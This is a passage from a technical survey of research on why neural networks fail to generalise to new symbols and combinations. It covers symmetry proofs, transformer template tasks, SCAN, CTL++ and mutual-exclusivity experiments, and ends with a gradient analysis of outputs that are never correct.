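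The 2021 paper also states the theorem for recurrent networks, which apply the same weights C to each letter in turn, but its proof does not establish this. The proof relies on C being equally likely with its columns for Y and Z in either order, but it swaps those columns for the second letter only, although both letters use the same C. A network that outputs the squared distance between Cu and Cv, where u and v are the codes of the two letters, meets the stated conditions. Yet it outputs 0 for YY and, with random columns, more than 0 for YZ. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether recurrent networks fail in practice.

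### Ratings for new letters and digits

Tupper and Shahriari trained networks with one to three hidden layers on the 24 matching words from AA to XX and 48 mismatched words made from the same letters. They repeated this 40 times. With one-hot codes, the average ratings for YY, ZZ, YZ and ZY were the same within statistical accuracy. With distributed codes, in which each letter was a random combination of 26 bits, the networks rated YY and ZZ above 0.5 but gave YZ and ZY the same high rating.

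Brugiapaglia and colleagues used the same words and also trained 40 networks of each kind. Their feedforward networks had 256 units in each hidden layer. In 2020 they trained these with Adam for up to 500 passes through the data, and in 2021 with gradient descent for 5,000 passes. They found no discernible difference between matching and mismatched new words with either one-hot codes or random perpendicular codes. The theorem does not cover the result for perpendicular codes trained with Adam.

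With three active bits per letter, the networks partly generalised. On average they rated YY and ZZ higher than YZ and ZY, though not close to the correct 1 and 0. This fits Marcus's idea of a training space. With 24 training letters, each bit has about a 95 per cent chance of being on in at least one of them, so a new letter usually consists of familiar bits. But Tupper and Shahriari's networks failed with distributed codes that also consisted of familiar bits. The experiments differed in both their codes and their training procedures, so they do not show which explains the different results.

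The 2021 paper also tested long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which are recurrent networks with gates that control what they remember. They did no better than the feedforward networks with one-hot codes, and showed a weaker preference for matching words with three active bits.

In another experiment, Brugiapaglia and colleagues replaced letters with images of handwritten digits. A vision network converted each image into ten probabilities, one for each digit, and a second network classified pairs of images as showing the same digit or different digits. They trained the second network on 2,400 pairs of images of the digits 0 to 7, of which 800 pairs matched. It classified new images of these digits extremely well.

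The network that compared digits generalised better to 8 and 9 when the vision network had made only one pass through its data than when it had made twelve. The vision network had learned all ten digits, and it classified them best after twelve passes. A well-trained vision network gives nearly all the probability to one digit, so its output is close to a one-hot code. After one pass the probabilities are more spread out, and an 8 shares some of its code with other digits.

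### Extending the theorem to output symbols

The theorem concerns inputs, but the same reasoning applies to outputs. The extension below follows from the theorem, though Brugiapaglia and colleagues do not state it.

Suppose a network has a separate output unit for each colour, and white and pink are both missing from the training pairs. Exchanging the names "white" and "pink" leaves the data unchanged. The weights leading to the two output units start from the same distribution, and softmax and cross-entropy treat all outputs alike. The network with these units exchanged is therefore as probable as the original at the start of training and after every step. Averaged over training runs,

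P(white | x) = P(pink | x)

for every input x. A single run may favour white, but only by chance.

If k outputs are novel, each receives on average an equal share of the probability the network gives to novel outputs, so the correct one receives at most 1/k. If ten of a hundred pairs are missing from training, expected accuracy on those ten cannot exceed 10 per cent.

Even an ideal learner does no better on an arbitrary mapping, but the limit rules out success on f(x) = x. Symmetry places no such limit on the ME score, because it allows a network to give novel outputs all of its probability or none. It therefore does not explain why networks prefer familiar outputs.

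If only the pair of E and white is missing, there is no second novel colour to exchange with white. Exchanging white and red would change the data, because A's colour would become white. The data stay the same only when whole pairs are exchanged, such as A with B and red with blue at the same time. These symmetries imply that, on average, the network gives red, blue, green and yellow the same probability, q, when the input is E. White then receives 1 − 4q, and symmetry allows any q between 0 and 0.25. The correct answer corresponds to q = 0, so the theorem allows it and cannot explain failure on a single missing pair. The way gradient descent treats outputs that are never correct provides an explanation.

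### Random and pretrained codes

One way around the theorem is to change the encoding. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, agreed with Marcus that networks cannot extend equality to new items when each input unit stands for one item or one yes-or-no property, but argued that this is a problem with these encodings, not with neural networks generally. Their networks represented each item by a vector of random real numbers, so every input unit was active for every item.

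Such a network can represent equality exactly. For items with two numbers each, a = (a₁, a₂) and b = (b₁, b₂), Geiger and colleagues gave weights for four hidden units that compute a₁ − b₁, a₂ − b₂, b₁ − a₁ and b₂ − a₂, replacing negative results with 0. The sum of the four is

|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂|,

which is 0 only if the items are identical. If a is (0.3, 0.8) and b is (0.5, 0.1), for example, the sum is 0.9.

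To test whether a network would learn something similar, they trained one with 100 hidden units on pairs of items, half of which consisted of two identical items. Each item was a vector of ten numbers, and no pair occurred twice. The test used only vectors absent from training. The network did better than chance almost immediately and became nearly perfect after somewhat more than 1,000 examples.

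The network learned faster when Geiger and colleagues pretrained the items' vectors. They assigned each item random yes-or-no properties and trained a different network to predict them, adjusting the vectors as well as the weights. Ten properties helped more than three or five.

The theorem does not apply here because no suitable transformation exists. Ten random vectors of ten numbers are almost always linearly independent, so a linear transformation that leaves all ten unchanged must leave every other vector unchanged. In the experiments with letters, by contrast, 24 codes in 26 dimensions left two dimensions free.

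A network that detects only rough similarity would pass this test, because two random vectors are rarely close together. Sinha, Webb and Cohen (2020), in *A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning*, raised a related objection to an earlier study that used random vectors of fifty numbers. They suggested that the new vectors might lie close enough to familiar ones for the network to interpolate between them. Geiger and colleagues allow that their network may have learned to simulate equality, but it succeeded without the built-in operation for comparing items that Marcus had thought necessary.

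Geiger and colleagues also had to change the network's output to reproduce the infant task, in which a sequence follows the pattern ABA. A standard network chooses among output units, and it would never choose the unit for an item outside the training vocabulary. Their LSTM instead produced a vector, and they took the item with the nearest vector as its answer. Each item then had the same code as an input and as an output, so two novel outputs were no longer interchangeable. The network learned the pattern from correct sequences alone and continued it with new items.

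Finally, they tested whether a network could compare relations. AA matches BB because the two items within each pair are identical, but AA doesn't match BC because B and C differ. A network that had learned only to compare single items solved this task without further training when they used it as a component.

### A memory that separates roles from symbols

Sinha and colleagues instead changed the architecture, building the Emergent Symbol Binding Network, which keeps the symbols separate from the part of the network that learns the rule. They tested it on a simplified version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a common intelligence test. The first row shows three symbols, such as a diamond, a triangle and a circle. The second row contains the same three in any order, with the last one missing. If the second row begins with the circle and the diamond, the answer is the triangle. The task is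 therefore a simple form of elimination, although all the candidates are in the input.

The network has an external memory with two columns and a controller, an LSTM that learns what to do with it. It works in four steps:

1. As each symbol arrives, the memory stores its code next to a "key", a vector that the controller has produced.
2. When a symbol arrives again, the network compares its code with the stored codes and retrieves the key next to the closest match.
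3. The controller receives only this key. It can learn, for instance, that after the keys for the third and first symbols it should ask for the second.
4. It produces a key for its request, and the memory returns the code stored next to the most similar key.

The controller never receives a symbol's code, so it learns the same rule whichever symbols occur. The comparison in step 2 also prevents the exchange that the theorem relies on. Replacing one Y in YY with Z changes which stored code matches, even if neither letter occurred in training. Exchanging Y and Z everywhere still makes no difference to the controller, but it only turns YY into ZZ.

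Sinha and colleagues used 100 symbols and withheld 0, 50, 85, 95 or 97 of them from training. They compared the Emergent Symbol Binding Network with an ordinary LSTM and with a Neural Turing Machine, which has an external memory but does not separate keys from symbols. With one-hot symbols, all three were nearly perfect when no symbols were withheld. The LSTM and the Neural Turing Machine got steadily worse as more were withheld, and fell to chance with 95 withheld. The Emergent Symbol Binding Network remained nearly perfect with 97 withheld, when its training set had three symbols in 36 arrangements.

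However, part of the system had already seen the withheld one-hot symbols. Sinha and colleagues had first trained a separate network to compress each of the 100 symbols into ten numbers and reconstruct it. They did not try training the whole system together on one-hot codes, because the input weights for the withheld symbols would have stayed untrained.

Sinha and colleagues trained the whole system together with images as symbols. When the network had to pick the answer from four options, it was again nearly perfect, even after training on only 360 problems with five symbols. When it had to draw the answer, no version of the system could do the task with withheld images, apart from a marginal success with 50 withheld. They attribute the failure to the part that draws the images, which had never learned to produce the withheld ones.

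### Transformers and new symbols

The transformer, the architecture behind large language models, has its own comparison mechanism. In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) used "template tasks" to study what this mechanism contributes. A template is a string with placeholders, such as αα, labelled +1, or αβ, labelled −1. The training examples fill the placeholders with one set of symbols, and the test examples use symbols that never occurred in training.

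They proved that fully connected feedforward networks with one-hot inputs must fail if the templates contain only placeholders and have different labels. Their proof uses the same kind of symmetry as Brugiapaglia and colleagues'. On average over training runs, the network gives the same output for every string of unseen symbols, regardless of the number of examples or training steps. With labels of +1 and −1, the expected squared error on at least one string is 1 or more, which is no better than always answering 0. The result holds for both gradient descent and Adam.

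A transformer represents each symbol in a string by a vector and uses attention to combine information from different positions. For each pair of positions, an attention head computes a score from the two vectors and two weight matrices, W_K and W_Q. The scores determine how much each position contributes to the result. If the rows of a matrix X are the one-hot codes of the symbols, XXᵀ shows which positions hold the same symbol. For AA, all four entries are 1, whereas for AB, the two entries that compare different positions are 0. Renaming the symbols does not change XXᵀ, so it is the same for BB as for AA.

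Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that a transformer with one layer can use this information to solve any such task with numerical labels, provided that no string fits two templates. The proof is for an idealised transformer of unlimited width in which only the last layer learns. With n training examples, its error is at most

C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

with a probability close to 1 − δ when n is large. C is a constant that depends on the task, and ρ measures the diversity of the symbols. If the most common symbol occurs in one per cent of the examples from a template, ρ is at most 100. More examples with the same few symbols reduce only the first term, so the guarantee requires many different symbols as well as many examples.

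The proof compares how similar different strings are to the network. In a fully connected network, AA is equally similar to BB and BC, because neither shares a symbol with AA in the same position. A new string such as DD is then equally similar to all the training strings, so their labels don't help predict its label. In a transformer, the repetition in AA and BB affects their similarity, so DD's similarities to the training strings are much like those of other strings with a repeated symbol.

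In experiments, standard transformers also got better at handling unseen symbols as the training set grew, but they needed a lot of data for such simple tasks. Boix-Adserà and colleagues therefore replaced the product W_K W_Qᵀ in each attention head with W_K W_Qᵀ + aI, where I is the identity matrix and a is a single trainable number. This change lets the head increase the weight of XXᵀ directly, and it cut the data needed by about a factor of ten on several tasks. *Abstractors and relational cross-attention* (2023) reports a similar benefit from a separate module for relations. It also concludes that transformers can learn relational tasks but need more data because they do not represent relations explicitly.

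Some of this structure can arise through training. Boix-Adserà and colleagues found that GPT-2, a language model trained by OpenAI on ordinary text, learned a template task better than the same architecture starting from random weights. In several of its attention heads, the diagonal of the weight matrix stood out strongly, roughly as if training had added a multiple of the identity matrix I. They suggest this may explain the advantage, but they did not test it by removing the diagonals.

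### Producing a symbol that training never used

Transformers had more trouble when the answer was a new symbol. The simplest case is copying, where the network learns A → A, B → B and C → C and then has to answer D for D. Boix-Adserà and colleagues considered a transformer that uses the same vector for a symbol as an input and as an output, so swapping outputs without also swapping inputs now changes the task. They still proved that when these vectors are very long, the loss on D does not fall at the start of training.

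Training on A, B and C changes the weights in directions determined by those symbols' vectors. Random vectors with many dimensions are almost at right angles to each other, so these changes have almost no effect on the new symbol D. The proof covers only the beginning of training, but in experiments transformers also copied new symbols worse as the number of dimensions grew.

One more number per attention head solves the problem. The matrices W_V and W_O determine what information a head passes on, and Boix-Adserà and colleagues replaced their product W_V W_Oᵀ with W_V W_Oᵀ + bI. Increasing b makes the head pass on the vector it receives, whatever the symbol, so what the network learns from A → A also applies to D. This resembles Marcus's network with a single weight w, which copied every number once it had learned to copy one. Together, the two changes added 288 numbers to the 117 million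 in GPT-2. They also slightly improved its predictions of Wikipedia text, lowering perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 16.83 to 16.40 on the larger of two collections.

Neither change lets a transformer infer that E goes with white. The colour is not a copy of the letter, and if E is the whole input, attention has only one position and gives it a weight of 1 whatever the symbol is. The network would have to compare white with the colours of A, B, C and D, but those pairs are not in the input.

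## Known symbols in new combinations, 2018 and after

A network can also fail on a symbol from its training data if the test puts that symbol in a new combination. For example, it may fail on "jump twice" after training on "jump" and "run twice". Elman and Marcus had argued about a handful of invented sentences of this kind. From 2018, researchers tested for this failure with thousands of computer-generated commands, on the kinds of network then used for machine translation.

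### The SCAN commands

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2018) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands, each paired with a sequence of actions. The commands use 13 words and the sequences use six actions, including LTURN (turn left) and RTURN (turn right).

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| jump thrice | JUMP JUMP JUMP |
| jump around right | RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP |
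| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |

The verbs "jump", "walk", "run" and "look" map one-to-one to actions. The mapping from whole commands to action sequences is many-to-one, since "walk twice" and "walk and walk" both give WALK WALK.

Lake and Baroni used pairs of recurrent networks, one to read the command word by word and turn it into a vector, and the other to produce the actions one at a time. They tried 180 configurations on each of several splits of the data into training and test commands.

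| Commands missing from training | Best accuracy on them |
|---|---|
| A random 20 per cent | 99.8% |
| All longer commands containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| All commands needing more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All longer commands containing "jump" | 1.2% |

In the random test, a network trained on only 4 per cent of the commands got about 93 per cent of the others right. But when "jump" appeared only by itself in training, the networks could hardly use it in longer commands, although they had seen "twice", "left" and "and" with every other verb.

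"Turn left" also occurred only by itself, but its action, LTURN, is part of the answer to "walk left" and many other commands, so the networks had practice in producing it among other actions. JUMP occurred only as a complete answer. The internal vector for "jump" was similarly isolated. Its cosine similarity to the nearest vector was only 0.15 (identical directions would give 1), compared with 0.73 between the vectors for "run" and "look".

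The network improved gradually as more of the longer "jump" commands were added to its training. With eight of them, it got 38 per cent of the others right, and with 32 it got 88 per cent. A learner that had found the rule for "twice" would not need those examples. Even with "turn left", where training generally succeeded, one network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

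### Later scores on SCAN

Later systems have scored far higher than 1.2 per cent on "jump". Jiang, Zhou and Bansal (2022) list results on the same test in *Mutual Exclusivity Training and Primitive Augmentation to Induce Compositionality*. LANE, a 2020 system that adds symbolic operations to a network, reached 100 per cent. T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters that had already been trained on a large amount of text, reached 98.3 per cent. Researchers have also had success with meta-learning, which trains a network on many small mappings.

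T5 did much worse on another split of SCAN, in which "around" appears with "left" during training but never with "right". It scored 49.2 per cent, while LANE again scored 100.

Length remains difficult for general language models that learn SCAN by ordinary fine-tuning, which trains them to predict each next piece of the correct answer. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned two models from 2024, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. On commands that needed longer sequences than any in training, Llama scored 11.9 per cent and Qwen 18.4 per cent. On the "turn left" test, they scored 69.0 and 78.1 per cent, both lower than Lake and Baroni's best small network in 2018.

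Fu and Liu then continued training with reinforcement learning. For each command the model produced eight complete answers, and each earned a reward of 1 if every action was right and 0 otherwise. Training made answers with above-average rewards more probable. This raised the scores on long sequences to 18.5 and 22.7 per cent. Giving partial credit for the right actions in the right pattern raised Llama's score to 23.4 per cent. The gains on "turn left" were only one to two and a half points.

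When Fu and Liu allowed ten attempts at each long command, the fine-tuned model and the models with reinforcement learning all found the correct answer about 24 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly made a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, and did little to extend the set of commands it could solve.

### Two groups of functions

SCAN makes it hard to see where inside a network a combination goes wrong. Compositional Table Lookup, which Adam Liška, Germán Kruszewski and Marco Baroni introduced in 2018, is small enough to inspect completely. It has eight symbols, here the numbers 1 to 8, and a set of functions named by letters. Each function is a random bijection from the eight symbols to themselves, so no two symbols map to the same output. The network has to store each function as a lookup table and apply several in sequence. Given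 "d a b 3", it looks up b(3), applies a to the result, and then applies d.

Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2022), in *CTL++*, turned this into a test of new combinations:

1. They generated 32 functions and divided them into two groups.
2. The training data included every function applied to every symbol, so no single lookup was new in the test.
3. The training data also included chains of up to six functions, but all the functions in a chain came from the same group.
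4. In the test chains, the functions alternated between the groups.

Suppose a belongs to one group and turns 2 into 6, while b belongs to the other and turns 6 into 1. Training contains "a 2" with the answer 6 and "b 6" with the answer 1. The test is "b a 2", and the answer is 1.

They also ran the reverse experiment, training on chains that alternated between groups and testing on chains within a group. Random guessing would give 12.5 per cent accuracy in both experiments.

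| Network | Trained within groups, tested across them | Trained across groups, tested within them |
|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional LSTM | 100% | 95% |
| Transformer | 75% | 21% |
| Neural Data Router | 75% | 34% |

The Neural Data Router is a modified transformer that handles chains longer than any in its training data almost perfectly. Here its results depended heavily on the random starting weights. It exceeded 95 per cent accuracy in about a third of 25 runs when tested across groups, and the ordinary transformer did so in a fifth. Neither model exceeded 95 per cent in any run of the reverse test.

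### One symbol in two codes

Because every function is a bijection, exactly one input makes it output 6. Csordás and colleagues could therefore make each of the 32 functions output 6 and compare the network's internal vectors just before it answered. In a run that failed, the vectors formed two clusters that matched the two groups of functions, so the network represented a 6 differently depending on which group produced it.

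Both codes for 6 lead to the correct answer when 6 ends the chain, so the training loss does not penalise the difference. Within a group, the next function always receives the code it was trained to process. The problem appears only when a function from one group has to continue from the other group's 6, because it has never received that code as input.

The same network had partly solved the problem for the symbol 3. All the functions in one group, and about half of those in the other, produced a code for 3 that every function could read. The rest produced a code that only their own group could read, so chains from the first group to the second worked, but chains from the second to the first often failed. In successful runs, every symbol had a single code.

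Csordás and colleagues had expected the network to learn shared codes anyway, because all functions used the same input vectors and final layer. To find out how much overlap between the groups was needed, they built another version in which some functions followed functions from both groups during training. Accuracy reached 100 per cent only when about 16 of the 32 functions linked the groups in this way, each for about six of the eight symbols. Few natural data sets would contain that much overlap.

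An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, tried to measure the consistency of internal codes with a single number. If Φ(e) is a network's vector for an expression e, a consistent network should satisfy

Φ(e₁ ∘ e₂) ≈ Φ(e₁) ⋆ Φ(e₂),

where ∘ combines two expressions and ⋆ is an operation that combines their vectors. An and Du trained small functions to serve as ⋆, and called the remaining mean squared error "homomorphism error". In small transformers that learned SCAN-like commands, inserting up to 15 meaningless words in the training commands raised this error for modifiers like "twice" from about 0.002 to 0.012. Accuracy on new commands fell from about 47 to 42 per cent. A curve fitted to these results explained 73 per cent of the variation in accuracy. Adding the error to the training loss then improved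 accuracy slightly (p = 0.023).

However, it is unclear what the error measures. In the version that An and Du added to the loss, the target vector for "jump twice" is the average of the vectors for "jump" and "twice". Since ⋆ receives both of those vectors, it could reach zero error by averaging them, whatever the network had learned. Even if the improvement in accuracy is real, it may not show that the network's codes became more compositional.

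### Reused boundaries

Li (2022), in *On a Built-in Conflict between Deep Learning and Systematic Generalization*, offers a more general explanation for failures on new combinations. For example, a network might have to name the colour and shape of an object after training only on blue rectangles and green triangles. Colour is easier to learn, so the network first finds a boundary between blue and green. That boundary also separates the rectangles from the triangles in training. If the network reuses it for shape, it fits the training data without learning anything about corners, and it calls a blue triangle a blue rectangle.

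Li turns this into an assumption about training. Suppose a network could learn either of two functions, f and g, and f gives two inputs the same output whenever g does. The assumption is that training is biased towards f, or at least not towards g, because f divides the inputs into no more regions than g does.

Suppose g gives some inputs an output that it gives to none of the training inputs. Let f give those inputs the output of some training example instead, and agree with g everywhere else. Both functions fit the training data equally well, but f has fewer regions, so training favours f. A network that follows this bias and fits its training data never produces a new output. Li suggests that the argument also covers a class that never occurred in training, such as white in the example of letters and colours.

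To test the effect of sharing hidden layers, Li merged pairs of images, such as a garment and a handwritten digit, and trained networks to classify both. Each kind of image had ten classes, and Li used 50 of the 100 combinations for training and the other 50 for testing. When the two answers depended on the same hidden layers, a fully connected network classified 9.2 per cent of the test pairs correctly, compared with 41.6 per cent when each answer had its own hidden layers. For a vision transformer, the figures were 3.8 and 29.3 per cent. Transformers that classified pairs of texts showed a smaller difference, 22.1 against 28.4 per cent.

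If the assumption held strictly, all of these scores would be zero, but Li treats it as a tendency. Sharing layers is not the only cause, because even networks with separate layers got most of the pairs wrong. Each of these networks still received the whole merged image, and in training the garment ruled out half of the digits.

### Modules that match the data

*On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically which kinds of separation are enough. It uses linear networks, which only multiply and add, so the whole course of training can be calculated.

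In one of their data sets, eight objects differ in size, shape and colour, with two options for each. Every object also has its own one-hot identity code. The network has to output a few turns that depend on the object's features, and a memorised behaviour unique to that object. It could fit the training data by predicting the turns from either the features or the identity codes.

Only the features allow the network to generalise. They vary in three independent directions, so three suitable objects are enough to determine how turns depend on the features, and four objects chosen at random are enough 91 per cent of the time. The identity codes vary in eight independent directions, so a network that relies on them has to be trained on all eight objects.

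Jarvis and colleagues proved that a network with one shared hidden layer always mixes the features with the identity codes, because gradient descent picks up the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs, and these involve both. Giving the turns their own hidden layer does not prevent this mixing if that layer still receives the identity codes. The network learns the general mapping separately only if one module connects features to turns and another connects identities to memorised behaviours.

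The result also held for a nonlinear network that read three handwritten digits in a row. It had to name each digit and identify the whole number as one of 1,000 classes. With shared layers, the second task made the network worse at naming the digits in new images. With separate layers, its error on the digits was close to zero. Jarvis and colleagues chose the modules themselves, and it is still unknown how a network could discover the right division.

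Separation can also be harmful, as with the two codes for 6. Functions that pass symbols to each other need a common code, unlike features and identities in the linear networks, which need separate paths. Modules with separate paths would not help with E and white, because one-hot letters share no features.

### A separate table for word meanings

Akyürek and Andreas (2021), in *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling*, built one useful division into the network by hand. They gave an LSTM a table, or lexicon, that translates single input words into single output symbols. The rest of the network can then concentrate on order and repetition. At each step, the probability of an output symbol w is

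p(w) = g · p_write(w) + (1 − g) · Σⱼ αⱼ L(xⱼ, w).

Here p_write is the network's ordinary prediction, αⱼ is the attention it gives to the input word xⱼ, and L(xⱼ, w) is the table's entry for that word and the symbol w. The number g, between 0 and 1, determines how much the network relies on its ordinary prediction. If g is 0.1, all the attention is on "jump" and the table translates "jump" as JUMP, then JUMP has a probability of at least 0.9, whether or not "jump" has ever occurred next to "twice".

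A simple program fills in the table before the network starts to learn. It pairs a word with a symbol if the symbol occurs in the output exactly when the word occurs in the input. Some vocabularies are not one-to-one, since "blessed" and "bless" can have the same translation. The program therefore also pairs a word with a symbol if the symbol always occurs when the word does, provided no other word matches that symbol exactly.

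This condition matters when "around" has appeared only with "left". Every command with "around" then produces LTURN, so correlation-based methods wrongly translate "around" as a left turn. The program rejects that translation because "left" already matches LTURN exactly.

If a word still has no translation and is not itself a possible output, Akyürek and Andreas divide its probability equally among the output symbols not yet matched to any word. With the other four letters matched to their colours, this rule would assign E to white. However, the program that fills in the table does this elimination, so the network does not have to learn it.

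They tested the method on SCAN and three other tasks. One was the small colour-word language that Lake, Linzen and Baroni had given to human participants, with only 14 training examples. Another was COGS, which involves converting English sentences into logical formulas that express their meaning. The last was English-to-Chinese translation, where the best version of the table raised the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, only from 24.2 to 25.5. The gains on the artificial tasks were much larger.

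| Task | LSTM | LSTM with the table |
|---|---|---|
| Colour words | 0% | 79% |
| SCAN, "jump" | 0% | 92% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 9% | 95% |
| COGS | 51% | 82% |

People averaged 81 per cent on the colour words. When the network had to learn the table during training, starting from equal probabilities, it reached only 56 per cent on COGS. It could already fit the training examples without a useful table, so training did little to produce one.

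### Penalties for repeating an output

Jiang and colleagues changed the loss function and the training data instead. They had noticed that on 80 per cent of the "jump" tests, a transformer left out JUMP and repeated an output from training. For example, it might respond to "jump left twice" with the actions for "walk left twice".

Their method, mutual exclusivity training, takes a training pair (x, y) and replaces one word of x with another of the same grammatical type to make a new input, x̃. The network then learns from the loss

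L = −log p(y | x) − log(1 − p(y | x̃)).

The second term penalises the model for giving the old output to the changed input. The penalty is about 2.3 if p(y | x̃) is 0.9 and about 0.1 if p(y | x̃) is 0.1. The method doesn't need a correct answer for x̃.

In the letters-and-colours example, replacing A, B, C and D with E would penalise red, blue, green and yellow as responses to E. The penalty is smallest when white has a probability of 1, so the loss contains the information that ordinary cross-entropy lacks. Training uses E but not its colour. If D's colour were missing too, the loss would steer the responses to both D and E towards yellow and white, but it would not stop the network from giving both letters the same colour. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that people would give two new inputs different outputs.

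SCAN does not strictly satisfy the assumption behind the penalty, because "walk and walk" and "walk after walk" have the same answer. The method still helped when a network already had some success. It raised a transformer's accuracy on COGS from 76.1 to 80.6 per cent, and an LSTM's accuracy on a SCAN test with new sentence structures from 13.5 to 38.7 per cent. The method did not help on the "jump" test, where the transformer started at 3.5 per cent.

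Jiang and colleagues suspected that SCAN has too few verbs. Only four words can precede "around left", so a network can memorise each phrase. They copied training examples and replaced the verbs with invented ones, so that "walk left twice" also appeared as "walk0 left twice", with WALK0 in the answer. Fifteen invented words raised the transformer's accuracy on "jump" to 63.7 per cent. One version of the penalty raised this to 73.9 per cent, but accuracy varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance. An LSTM with the same invented words reached only 3.3 per cent.

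The invented verbs have an advantage over GECA, an older method that makes new examples by recombining pieces of existing ones. GECA reached 87 per cent on "jump", partly because its new examples can include the combinations in the test. When Jiang and colleagues added another verb, "dax", after the examples had been generated, the transformer with GECA scored 6.3 per cent on it. The transformer scored 65.4 per cent with invented verbs, and 75.8 per cent with the penalty as well. Neither method helped much with new kinds of phrases or deeper nesting in COGS, where accuracy stayed at about 1 per cent or below.

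### Tasks in which actions interact

In *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) argue that SCAN and similar tasks are too easy because the command already names the actions and their order, and each action has the same effect whatever comes before it. In their alternative, TranSGrid, a network receives two 6 × 6 boards of digits and must produce a sequence of moves that turns one into the other. The moves shift or swap rows and columns or rotate blocks of four cells, so a later move can undo or hide part of an earlier one.

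Qi and colleagues trained transformers on 30 million examples with up to nine moves. The largest model, with 88 million parameters, solved 79.6 per cent of an ordinary test set but only 55.3 per cent of the TranSGrid problems, which they built to contain more interacting moves. On the hardest third, with solutions of nine to twelve moves, it solved 15.8 per cent. Some of those solutions were longer than any in training, but the gap also appeared at lengths seen in training.

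When Qi and colleagues rearranged the problems so that moves affected separate parts of the board, the largest model's score rose to 78.4 per cent. The number of moves was the same, which is good evidence that interactions between moves had caused the difficulty. In another version they supplied every move except the last, and the score rose to 65.3 per cent. They attribute this rise to the network no longer having to work backwards from the goal, but the network also had only one move left to predict.

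SCAN also does not test elimination, so a network could score 100 per cent on it and still answer red for E.

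## Networks that send novel words to familiar meanings, 2019 and after

Gandhi and Lake's hundred-symbol experiment tested elimination directly, because its only structure was the one-to-one rule. They paired words with objects by a random permutation, gave each word and object a one-hot code, and trained networks on 90 of the pairs. Then they activated the input unit for one of the ten remaining words, as an experimenter might ask a child for "a dax".

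Each network first turned the word into an embedding, a vector of 20 or 100 trainable numbers. Some versions passed the embedding through a hidden layer, and all ended in a softmax over the 100 objects. Gandhi and Lake varied the activation function, training procedure, learning rate and regularisation, and evaluated more than 400 networks. For each one they measured the ME score, the total probability it assigned to the ten novel objects when shown a novel word.

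An untrained network scores about 0.1, which amounts to a neutral guess, and an ideal learner scores 1. None of the trained networks behaved like the ideal learner. In almost all of them, the score fell along with the training loss until familiar objects had most or all of the probability, which is the opposite of mutual exclusivity.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, did not stop networks from mapping novel words to familiar meanings. Entropy regularisation, which rewards a network for spreading its probability over many outputs, kept the score at its untrained level but also made the network less confident about words it had learned. Both methods pull predictions towards an even spread, so neither makes a network favour unused objects over used ones.

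Gandhi and Lake also removed the bias units, normalised the weights and, in informal experiments, trained on thousands of pairs. They found no version that reliably showed mutual exclusivity. A reviewer of their paper objected that they had run each exact setting only once, but expected repeated runs to look similar.

Gandhi and Lake found the same result in sequence-to-sequence networks, the type used for translation at the time. This version had 20 pairs, and the networks learned ten of them from 1,000 sequences of one to five words. Each word corresponded to the object at the same position in the output. For the test, they replaced each word in the training sequences with a novel one with probability 0.2 and measured the ME score at the replaced positions. The score dropped to zero within a few training iterations, with or without attention, although the networks learned the training sequences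 perfectly.

### Why training lowers unused outputs

Any probability that a network gives to an unused object reduces the probability left for the correct one. The gradient shows how training responds to this. If t is the correct output, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −log pₜ = −zₜ + log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …),

and its derivative with respect to the score zⱼ is

∂L/∂zⱼ = pⱼ − 1 if j is the correct output, and pⱼ if it is not.

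*Straight to the Gradient* (2021) uses the same formula to analyse language models. The score is zⱼ = bⱼ + wⱼ · h, where bⱼ is the output's bias, wⱼ its weights and h the vector from the layer below. For an output that is never correct, the gradient on the bias is therefore pⱼ in every training example. Softmax never makes the probability pⱼ exactly zero, so this gradient is always positive and gradient descent can only lower the bias.

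Training can lower an output's score even if that output does not appear in the loss. *X-Token* (2026) studies distillation, in which a small language model learns to imitate a larger one with a different vocabulary. One common loss compares only the tokens that the two vocabularies share. *X-Token* proves that training with this loss still lowers the scores of the small model's other tokens, because they contribute to the sum that softmax divides by.

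Marcus's input independence still applies on the input side. The embedding of a novel word receives no gradient, so it keeps its random starting values and carries no information about the word. The network's answer therefore depends mostly on which outputs training has made more or less likely in general.

The example with letters and colours is small enough to calculate by hand. Suppose a network has one weight from each letter to each colour and one bias for each colour, with no embedding layer. All weights and biases start at 0, the learning rate is 1, and each step uses the sum of the gradients from the four training pairs.

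At the start, each colour has a probability of 0.2. White is wrong for all four letters, so its bias falls by 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. Red is right for A and wrong for the other three, which gives a gradient of (0.2 − 1) + 3 × 0.2 = −0.2, so its bias rises by 0.2. Blue, green and yellow rise by the same amount. The weights from E stay at 0, and the answer for E depends on the biases alone:

P(white | E) = exp(−0.8) / (exp(−0.8) + 4 exp(0.2)) ≈ 0.08.

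| Training steps | Probability of the right colour for A, B, C or D | Probability of white for E |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.084 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.064 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.036 |

Gradient descent moves white's probability towards 0, but more and more slowly, because the change in white's bias is proportional to the probability that white still receives for the training letters. The symmetry argument was compatible with any probability for white in this example.

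The calculation also suggests why thousands of pairs did not help. Every additional pair is another case in which the unused outputs are wrong.

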